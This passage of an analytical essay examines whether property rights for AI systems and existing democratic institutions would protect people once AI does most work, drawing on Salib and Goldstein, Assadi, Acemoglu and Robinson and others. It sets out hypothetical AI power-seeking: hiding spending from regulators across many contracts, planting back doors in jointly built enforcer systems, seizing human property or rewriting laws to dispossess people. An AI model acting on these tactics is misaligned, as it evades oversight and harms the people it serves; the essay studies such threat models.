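They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in both cases each group could hurt the other and produced things the other could use. Human owners in an automated economy might be unable to hurt AI agents or produce anything the agents could use.

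### AI systems too strong to need a deal

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. Low-power systems are ones that people can reliably control. High-power systems could defeat humanity with little loss to themselves and would gain nothing from trading with it, so having rights would not change how they behaved. Moderate-power systems could do great damage but would risk a lot in a war.

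Even a very capable AI might avoid war with people if they could destroy things it valued, or if hiring them freed scarce computing power for better uses. But if energy were scarce, the AI would have reason to take the energy that people need to live.

People can also lose much of their property without a war. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to end up with half of the remaining 80 per cent, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 per cent. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it expects 76 per cent from a war and people expect 4, so a peaceful settlement could leave people with anything from 4 to 24 per cent. If they owned half of everything beforehand, they would have to give up at least 26 per cent of all resources to keep the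 peace.

Rights could also help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or better versions of itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding all three, at least without human oversight. AI systems might have to report what they used computing power for, and would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Fines would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, because a breach might do no immediate harm. People could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems far more than it would hurt people.

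These rules make sense, but regulators would have to notice when an AI broke them. An AI trying to become stronger could hide its spending by dividing it among thousands of innocent-looking contracts. As the capacity gap grew, people would need the rules more, but regulators would find them harder to enforce.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi expects that people may eventually produce nothing and live entirely on what they own. He argues that even AI systems that didn't want to hire people would have reason to respect their property, because each system would fear having its own property taken next.

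Assadi's main example is Alaska. Everything in the state, apart from federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so there would also be less for the winners to buy.

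In this view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. It doesn't require AI systems to like people, trade with them or fear them. Assadi also says, in the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent when the Bolsheviks abandoned secure property between 1918 and 1921, nationalising industry and seizing grain. A civil war was under way, so seizures can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the farmers and factory owners who ran the economy. Seizing property from people who produced nothing might do much less damage.

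A simple calculation shows how strong the fear would have to be. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, 1 − h. If the AI systems seize the human share, they own everything, but the precedent creates a probability p that they will later lose it all. On average they end up with 1 − p, so if fighting costs nothing, seizure pays only when

p < h.

Human property becomes less tempting for AI systems to steal as people's share of total wealth shrinks. If people own half of everything, AI systems will hold back only if they think the precedent carries a risk of more than 50 per cent that they will later lose everything themselves. If people own 2 per cent, a risk of just over 2 per cent is enough to deter them.

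### Three conditions for the fear to work

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI surpasses everyone else, since it would have nobody to fear. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software faster and faster. He describes a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a larger one. Assadi thinks r for AI is about as likely to have been above 1 recently as below it. But a sudden explosion in software progress would also have to happen without many new chips or much new outside data, so he puts its probability at only 5 to 10 per cent.

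AI systems must also find it hard to act together. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree if they can't prove how strong they are or commit to keeping a promise. Some expect AI systems to solve this by reading each other's code. Assadi replies that neural networks are too opaque for that, even to themselves. Two AI systems could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but either might hide a back door in it.

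Finally, AI systems need to join the human economy gradually. They are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Assadi expects a long period in which they work alongside people and acquire property under human law. By the time they no longer need human work, they would depend on that law to deal with one another. If they quickly caught up on the tasks they are worst at, this period would be shorter, and they might then own too little to care about the law.

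### What conquerors left their subjects

Assadi argues that when strong societies met weak ones in the past, the strong rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after independence. In the AXRP interview, he adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. According to a Mongol chronicle, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead.

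All of these conquerors needed their subjects. The Spanish and the British found it easier to rule through local nobles, and the Mongols could collect taxes only from people who were alive and working. These cases are therefore better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's argument, which relies on human work being useful, than for Assadi's.

Assadi finds the case of Tasmania most worrying. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia thousands of years before Europeans arrived. British colonists killed many of the Tasmanians in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where most of them died, although some Tasmanians who lived elsewhere have living descendants. Assadi thinks this happened because the gap in technology was enormous, the Tasmanians had no authority that could negotiate for them, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He hopes gradual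 integration would prevent something similar with AI.

The Cherokees' experience casts doubt on that hope. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American nations to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, and to give up the rest of their land under pressure. The Cherokees took up farming, set up a government modelled on the American one, and had treaties with the United States. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's government drove the Cherokees out.

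Assadi thinks taking Cherokee land was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other nations good reason not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. That may be true for the country as a whole, but the settlers got the farms, while soldiers and taxpayers elsewhere fought and funded the wars. AI systems could have the same problem. An AI that owned 1 per cent of all AI wealth could keep everything it stole from people and bear only about 1 per cent of the harm from reduced confidence in property rights.

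Even under Jefferson's plan, the Cherokees would have lost most of their land. In the interview, Assadi suggests they might have needed only a tenth of it for farming, and he calls the plan economically rational but unjust. If AI systems treated people in the way he considers rational, people could still lose nine tenths of their property.

### Could AI systems exclude only humans?

Filan's main objection in the AXRP interview is that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing, so an AI with a job would have little to fear. Assadi replies that weaker AI systems that are useful today will later become obsolete. If they help to rob people for being useless, they help to set a rule that will later apply to them. The strongest systems may never become obsolete, but they might still employ weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher pay if they no longer thought their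 property was safe.

This is a good reply if AI systems would seize property from owners who are no longer useful, but they could also seize it because its owners are human. That rule would never apply to an AI, however obsolete it became. Similar rules have lasted among people. In the American South, slaveholders denied property to enslaved people for generations while their own property stayed secure, and most white Southerners had no reason to fear being enslaved.

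Drawing such a line can damage trade. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. This supports Assadi's claim that seizures frighten people who aren't the targets. But Portugal kept the Inquisition despite the lost business, and losing the merchants hurt trade more than losing idle human owners would.

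AI systems might also cooperate in ways that people can't. Assadi points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach understands almost nothing about how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon doesn't take his property. He argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. However, the same law and police protect both Amazon and the ice cream seller, so Amazon's restraint is much weaker evidence about AI agents than it would be if Amazon controlled the police.

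Filan tests Assadi's argument with the harder case of pigs. If fear of being next makes agents treat weaker beings well, people who worry about how AI will treat them should stop killing animals to set a good example, but most don't. Assadi answers that pigs don't refrain from violence, and that most people have never thought about stronger beings coming after them, whereas AI systems will certainly expect better AI systems. Even so, most people who do expect stronger beings still eat meat, so this fear doesn't seem to change behaviour much among those who have thought about it most.

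Filan also worries about a chain reaction. If there are 200 powerful AI systems and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of deciding to seize human property, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent. Once one succeeds, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system they all use. They would have to do so reliably, because people might never recover from a single failure.

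The fear of being expropriated next probably offers humans some protection while there are many AI systems with different abilities and owners. But this depends on AI systems seeing themselves as possible victims, and they could easily reason that what happens to humans won't happen to machines.

### Taking property without breaking the law

AI systems wouldn't need to steal anything if they could change the law. Suppose a family lives in a house on land that would be worth 10 million as a data centre site. A new law taxes all land at 2 per cent of its value in its most profitable use, so the family owes 200,000 a year. They can't pay, so they have to sell. The sale makes them rich for a while, but the same tax applies wherever they want to live, and rents rise to cover it.

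No AI would see this as a sign that it might be next, because the tax is the same for everyone and AI companies already put their land to its most profitable use. Many economists today favour such a tax. Assadi's argument applies to open seizure, which would alarm other owners, but much less to a general rule that happens to hurt only people. Inflation could have a similar effect if people held most of their savings in cash or bonds. So could a rule requiring owners to respond to legal notices within a second.

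Salib and Goldstein discuss the opposite danger, that human governments might tax AI systems so heavily that the systems' rights became worthless. They reply that governments rarely treat foreign companies or immigrants who can't vote this way, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them. By the same logic, AI systems that controlled the law would have little reason to spare people who had nothing to offer them.

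People who control AI systems could pose the same danger, even if the systems were perfectly obedient. A small group that controlled the strongest systems would no longer need the goodwill of ordinary shareholders, and it could rewrite property rules in its own favour so that shareholders lost their property. Some still expect today's rules to survive the transition, because AI companies and officials are already rich under them and would have little time to design new ones.

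### Shared law or shared values

In a 2009 essay that Assadi cites, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether robots share human values and more about whether robots share human laws. He compared preparing for a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to be law-abiding enough to respect their savings. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, they would have a reason to maintain those laws.

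Relying on law to protect human property has practical advantages over relying on AI agents' values. People already do business with strangers whose values they dislike, and a court can judge whether someone paid a debt more easily than whether they are good. A law can also stay the same when developers replace an AI with a new version whose values may differ.

The comparison works only if AI systems use the same law as people. They might instead settle their own disputes through private systems that work in milliseconds and cover things human law doesn't, such as what happens to a debt when the debtor splits into two copies. Human courts would then handle only cases that involved people. AI systems could close those courts without disrupting their own affairs, so the precedent would carry little risk for them. Perhaps the best protection is to make AI systems depend on human courts and land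 registries in their dealings with one another, if those institutions can become fast enough to be useful.

A retiree can also leave if the country turns hostile, and the people there expect to grow old themselves. People couldn't leave an economy run by AI. Once AI systems no longer needed the law, only their values, or the values of whoever controlled them, would protect human property. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to work on law as well as on values, but not to choose one over the other.

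### Safer property, but less of it

Giving AI systems property rights would make people poorer than if they kept owning obedient AI. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year after running costs, of which AI systems earn 600, land and other capital 350, and human workers 50. If people own everything, including the AI systems, they receive all 1,000. If the AI systems keep their earnings, except for a tenth that goes to the companies that built them, people receive 460 and AI systems 540. AI systems that save most of their income can then buy land and capital, so the human share keeps falling.

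In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that AI systems will more or less inevitably come to own most property, because they will earn higher wages than people and invest the money. But they can keep their wages only if the law gives them the rights he proposes, so those rights would speed up the shift.

In return, people might get more safety. Assadi guesses that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. If he is right, granting these rights is easily worth more than half of human income. These are one person's guesses, though, and the rights could increase the risk if AI systems used their wealth to become so strong that they were no longer a threat to one another.

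Filan also asks why a company would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answers that the company would train it to want to hand most of them over. If nobody knew how to do that reliably, few companies would invest, so the policy would slow AI development when alignment was hard. But an AI that reliably gave away its wages could presumably also learn to leave human property alone, so giving it property rights would add little. Assadi agrees that his proposal would matter much less if alignment were certain to last forever. He expects AI values to drift over many generations, and he sees property rights as protection for when they do.

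People could keep ownership of AI systems for now and grant them rights when their loyalty starts to weaken. But Salib and Goldstein want the rights in place before AI systems become dangerous, and people may not be able to tell when that is about to happen. Governments could test limited rights earlier, for example by letting some AI systems hold small accounts to spend on their own goals, with a cap on the total.

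They could also give humans a permanent stake. Unlike shares in today's companies, a tenth of all AI earnings, divided equally among all people, would remain a tenth however fast AI systems grew. It would give an income to people who own no land or shares, such as Rosa. But AI systems would have to keep paying it after they became strong enough to refuse, and by the earlier calculation, they would gain more by abolishing a larger stake.

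## Whether political rights survive when the state no longer needs its citizens' work

A permanent share of AI earnings would give Rosa an income only as long as a government collected the money and paid her. Court judgments, liability rules and taxes on capital also need a government willing to enforce them for people. Governments have good reasons to enforce them today, because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. If AI systems could do all of this, people could still vote, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring them.

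### How a state could stop needing people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money as taxpayers, workers or customers, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of these incentives once AI does the work.

Tax revenue would probably change first. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Suppose an economy produces 1,000, of which workers earn 600 and pay 30 per cent in tax, while owners of capital earn 400 and pay 15 per cent. The government collects 240, three quarters of it from labour. AI then raises output to 1,200 but cuts workers' earnings to 120. At the same tax rates, revenue falls to 198, although the economy has grown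 by a fifth.

Higher taxes on the remaining wages could not fill the gap for long. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that labour taxes can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable wages respond to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP when capital earns 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital earns 90 per cent. In the example, the government could restore its revenue by raising the tax on capital to about 19 per cent, and would then get 85 per cent of its revenue from capital.

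Drago and Laine expect a state that earns little from its citizens' work to spend less on them, because it gets no financial return from educating them or keeping them healthy. The state may also worry that taxing AI companies to pay everyone a generous income would leave it behind rival states that spent the money on more AI.

A ruler who orders police to fire on a crowd or officials to falsify an election needs them to obey, but AI systems could replace those who might refuse. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that once a country's output and military strength no longer depend on its population, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

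Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, reject the idea that artificial general intelligence promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". Even if they are right that governments will still need people to run them, a ruler who needed a few thousand loyal officials instead of several million would have far fewer people to please.

### What oil states show

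The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which rely heavily on income from resources such as oil. Many have treated their people badly. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway has saved its oil money in a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. By Drago and Laine's figures, both governments get roughly a third of their revenue from natural resources, so that share alone can't explain the difference.

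Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, but Drago and Laine also cite better evidence, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti of countries before and after they found oil. Most became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

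Dictatorships with similar oil wealth also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide public services to win support. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once the threat has passed.

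Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, dispute that the comparison applies to AI. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped establish the theory, required a rentier state's income to come from abroad. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and needs only a few citizens to extract and sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would need the cooperation of the owners, who could stop production or refuse to pay, much as workers can strike.

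Owning the AI systems gives the owners leverage over the government, but how much that helps everyone else depends on who the owners are. The government would have to listen to 50 million citizens if they owned the systems, but might need to listen to only five companies if those companies owned them. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large resource income, but about 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from other sources, and the country still depends on human workers, police and soldiers. No democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work.

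### Why elites gave people the vote

Britain extended the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, which let poorer people tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites agreed to this because they feared revolution and only the vote could make their promises of redistribution believable.

In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority, who can always overthrow the elite and take over the economy. But a revolt destroys part of the economy. In most years it would destroy too much for the poor to gain from revolting, while in others they would gain.

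Suppose total income is 1,000 a year. The poor, who are 90 per cent of the population, together earn 300, and the elite earn 700. A revolt in a favourable year would leave the poor with 550 a year from then on. The highest workable tax is half of all income, because above that people would move their activity out of the government's reach. If the government takes half and shares it equally, the poor pay 150 and receive 450, so they end up with 600.

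When revolt threatens, the elite could offer the poor this 600 without giving up power. But the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. If revolt is a real threat in one year out of five, they would get 600 in that year and 300 in the other four, an average of 360. They would do better to revolt and get 550. If the elite give them the vote instead, the poor can set the tax and get 600 every year, so they have no reason to revolt. The elite also do better this way, because they keep 400 instead of losing everything.

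When the poor can threaten revolt more often, the elite has less need to give them the vote. If revolt were possible in nine years out of ten, the poor would average 570 from the elite's temporary payments and could accept those instead. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. They later corrected the formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responded to the correction, so the exact cut-offs deserve less weight than the reasoning.

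The history broadly fits. Inequality in England and Wales rose until about 1871 and then fell sharply by 1901, while taxes grew from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, after which Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and middle-class pressure probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. To the extent that these other causes mattered, democracy depends less on people's ability to revolt.

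### What happens when revolt stops working

The original model assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, and that a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing. Revolting is then worth 550p a year on average. To prevent it, the elite must give the poor a lasting gain of

550p − w,

where w is what the poor already earn. The last column below shows what happens if AI cuts their earnings from 300 to 50 but total income stays at 1,000.

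| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Gain needed if the poor earn 300 | Gain needed if the poor earn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 250 | 500, more than the highest tax could provide |
| 80 per cent | 140 | 390 |
| 50 per cent | none | 225 |
| 20 per cent | none | 60 |
| 5 per cent | none | none |

People who still earn 300 lose their leverage once a revolt's chance of success drops below about 55 per cent. People who lose their wages are more willing to revolt because they have less to lose, so automation could at first increase what they can demand. But once the chance of success is below about 9 per cent, even people who earn only 50 are better off not revolting. As that chance approaches zero, the elite need not offer them anything.

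In a chapter on AI and democracy, Boix notes that military inventions from metal arms to chemical weapons have shifted the balance of power between states and citizens. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could shift it much further, because they would also remove the soldiers who might change sides.

Most people in rich countries already have the vote, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume nobody can take it away. They acknowledge coups happen but think excluding voters is costly once political parties exist. In the example, democracy costs the elite 300 a year. A coup that cost them 9,000 in strikes, mutinies and lost output would take 30 years to pay off, but only three years if AI workers and soldiers reduced that cost to 900.

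Citizens and rulers could in principle avoid the conflict by agreeing to share the gains from AI. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) stresses, in its background to the Nobel Prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, that inefficient institutions often persist because of a commitment problem. A ruler who no longer fears the public can't easily convince it that today's promises will still hold in ten years.

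### Why leaders provide public goods

Democratic leaders also have a reason to serve the public that does not depend on revolt. Selectorate theory, which political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith helped develop, assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part whose support the leader needs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that a directly elected president needs about half the voters. A prime minister may need only a quarter (half the voters in half the districts), and a military junta needs a handful of officers.

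Suppose a leader can spend 1,000 either on payments to supporters or on a clean water system worth 5 to each resident. If the leader's coalition has ten essential supporters, each can be paid 100, which they value far more than clean water. With 500 supporters, each payment is only 2, so the water system wins more support. The leader switches to water once the coalition passes 200. Public goods such as clean water, roads and security reach everyone, so people outside a large coalition benefit too.

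The theory doesn't depend on citizens working. An elected leader whose government got all its money from AI would still need votes, and public goods would still be the cheapest way to win them.

### The case that markets and democracy will adapt

Goldstein and Salib build on selectorate theory to defend liberalism, by which they mean market economies under democratic government. They compare people who predict disempowerment with Karl Marx, who saw pressure on wages, growing fortunes and concentrated power in the early industrial economies and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages in liberal countries rose far above their level in his time, power spread more widely and elected governments built welfare states. Nobody could have planned this in detail or guessed that coal mining jobs would give way to jobs such as ultrasound technician.

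They expect markets to remain useful because prices reveal knowledge that people can't easily put into words, which even a very capable AI planner would struggle to obtain. Owning a key resource early doesn't guarantee lasting control, since high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. Standard Oil and US Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates its market today. Governments can also break up companies that become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

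Goldstein and Salib concede that one benefit of democracy, pooling voters' knowledge, may become less valuable as machines get better at prediction. But being able to remove a bad government without bloodshed becomes more valuable when the future is harder to predict and when rulers might otherwise live and govern for centuries. Elections and minority rights also help groups with different values compromise, which would matter more if those groups included AI systems.

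Some people think voters would respond to mass unemployment by demanding redistribution, since most of them would need it. If the state gave people enough money, they would remain the economy's main customers, and firms would keep producing what people wanted. Even if one private company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax, regulate or expropriate it. This would slow growth, but voters would gain, and the company's few owners couldn't outvote them.

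Goldstein and Salib have two replies to the worry that revolt will become impossible. New technology might put powerful weapons in ordinary people's hands, giving rulers more to fear. The AI agents that a state uses to control people might have their own goals and, if they were poor, want redistribution too. Neither reply offers people much security. Weapons that could kill thousands are badly suited to demanding fairer taxes, and rulers would probably respond with more surveillance. AI agents that forced a ruler to share wealth might keep it for themselves.

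They are also sceptical of "lock-in", in which one set of values controls the future permanently. The best-known argument that this could happen assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no institution in history has had. Elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance. This is a good answer for the world as a whole, but a government that dominates only its own country can still take away its people's political rights, and many have done so.

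Goldstein and Salib think existing institutions must change. If each AI system had a vote, for example, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and effectively buy an election. They suggest denying votes to AI systems that simply follow a person's wishes, capping the total weight of AI votes, or limiting how fast AI systems can copy themselves. Countries would probably need to put such rules in their constitutions.

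### Would the coalition stay large?

The comparison with Marx is weaker if, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, the reforms that proved him wrong happened largely because workers could threaten a revolution. Carvalho similarly argues that rich countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolts. The gains from growth also reached workers slowly. Irwin and colleagues note that from 1790 to 1830, British output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated, partly because workers lacked bargaining power. An economy that no longer needed workers might never reach the later stage, when they shared in those gains.

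Selectorate theory has a similar gap, because it explains why a leader with a large coalition provides public goods, but not why the coalition stays large. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, leaders prefer to depend on a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, because each supporter is then easy to replace and has good reason to be loyal.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* also examines how leaders respond when revolt threatens. A leader can provide more public goods, which gives people less reason to rebel, or suppress "coordination goods" such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which makes it harder for people to organise. The choice again depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Suppression normally hurts the economy, because workers and businesses need information and contact with one another.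 Leaders with oil or foreign aid can afford that loss, and they often shrink the coalition afterwards.

AI could reduce the economic loss from suppressing citizens, even in a country without oil. A government that cuts off people's communications might lose a fifth of the country's output if people do the work, but hardly any if AI agents do it and can still exchange information.

Even so, the theory implies that established democracies have some protection. Leaders respond with suppression mainly when their coalition is already small, while those with large coalitions usually do better by providing more public goods. This matches Masi and Ricciuti's finding that fairly strong democracies survived the discovery of oil. Goldstein and Salib are therefore probably right that a democracy wouldn't collapse merely because its revenue came from AI.

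The greater danger is that the coalition a ruler depends on can shrink without any change to the voting rules. Suppose a president loses an election but refuses to leave. Today, the president might need 100,000 soldiers, police and officials to keep obeying, and many would refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and 50 people controlled the systems, the president would need only those 50. Voters would still have the legal right to choose a leader, but nobody would enforce their choice.

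The same problem affects the company that owns all the AI. Voters could easily expropriate it if the government could enforce the law without the company's systems, but those systems might also run the tax office, the banks and the police. Carvalho warns that AI companies could cut off a whole country's access to critical services, in effect calling a national strike. The companies that replaced workers would then have the leverage over the state that workers once had.

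Whether political rights survive therefore depends a lot on how many independent parties control capable AI. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which a government owns a single dominant system, and another in which many cheap models can do most valuable work. In the second, voters, courts and opposition parties could have capable systems of their own, and a president would find it much harder to rely on only 50 people.

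### Fewer people running larger organisations

Power could also concentrate without a coup. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Networkers take in information over the internet, apply what they know and send out text, data or images that guide others. AI systems can learn to do this from examples of experts' work, so Myerson thinks these often well-paid jobs are particularly at risk.

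Earlier inventions made human judgment more useful, as motors replaced muscle and electric circuits carried information over long distances. During the twentieth century, a growing share of people worked in the networks that ran companies and governments. Myerson suggests that this large, educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could instead push people back towards caretaking jobs while fewer people direct larger organisations.

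Democracy could weaken well before wages collapse, while most people still have jobs. Suppose 2,000 officials in 50 towns decide who receives welfare benefits. They know how the system works, and any of them can object to an unfair rule, tell a journalist about it or run for office. If 40 people in the capital manage the same system with AI agents, the former officials may all find work as carers or builders, but they will have lost their influence over benefits.

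Myerson warns that concentrated power could undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. His earlier work on federalism suggests that these matter because a mayor or governor who runs a place well earns a reputation and can become a serious rival to national leaders. If a central AI system made most local decisions, voters would have fewer chances to find out who could govern. But cheap AI could help local democracy by giving a small town the legal and financial advice that only large cities can afford today, provided that the town could choose its own system.

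Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidise education, because people and firms will invest less in human skills when machines can do the same work. He calls current predictions about AI's social effects informed speculation and thinks the countries that adopt AI first have the most reason to be careful.

### Remedies that would bind in time

People can demand the most while governments still need them, but what they win will protect them later only if it is hard to reverse. Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that AI models process and AI companies commonly charge for. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe $0.10 to the country where people used the model, so countries without AI companies would also get a share of the revenue.

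Cloud companies would enforce the token tax. They would first check an AI company's reported token counts from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and they would inspect the model's internal workings only as a last resort. Models that firms run on their own hardware remain an unsolved problem. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims reviewers with AI agents would therefore pay no token tax on their work, and the tax would raise little in an economy where AI systems mostly served one another.

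Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. Acting early would help, but a later government could repeal the tax or keep the revenue for itself. The tax would make the state more dependent on income from AI. The tax could pay for schools and benefits, but it wouldn't give people a way to insist that the state provide them.

American politicians have proposed several such taxes. One bill would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's proposed "AI Horizon Fund" would use technology companies' profits to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Neither has become law. Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of voters in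 battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. The main obstacle therefore seems to be neither a shortage of ideas nor public opposition.

Shared ownership could be harder to reverse. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The stock would go into a new sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The plan, which is also only a proposal, would pay dividends to the public and fund housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

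Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose capital the state constitution has protected since 1976. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. The constitution protected the fund but not the payments, even though the adults who received them could vote.

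State ownership also has a political drawback. By Goldstein and Salib's reasoning, a government that owned half of the AI industry would need less cooperation from its citizens because, like a Gulf monarchy with oil, it would rely less on taxing private owners. Giving every citizen shares that they couldn't sell would avoid this, because the government would have to take property from millions of people to get the income back. The shares would still need protection from dilution as new companies grew, and their owners would still need courts to enforce their rights.

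Limits on AI in government posts would protect enforcement more directly. A country could reserve key positions in the police, army, courts, tax service and election offices for people, so that a ruler would still need many people to obey. The European Union has a much narrower rule: since 2018, its data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. This can protect someone when a computer rejects their benefits claim, but it sets no minimum number of human officials, so a government could follow it and still replace most of its staff.

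Reserving posts for people would make government slower and more expensive, and human officials have often carried out terrible orders. But such a rule would be harder to abolish by force than a tax, because a ruler would need the cooperation of the people whose jobs it protects. Military competition is probably its weakest point, since a country whose rivals had automated their armies would feel pressure to do the same. That country could use AI against foreign attack and still require human police and soldiers at home, as long as it could stop anyone from turning the automated weapons on its own citizens.
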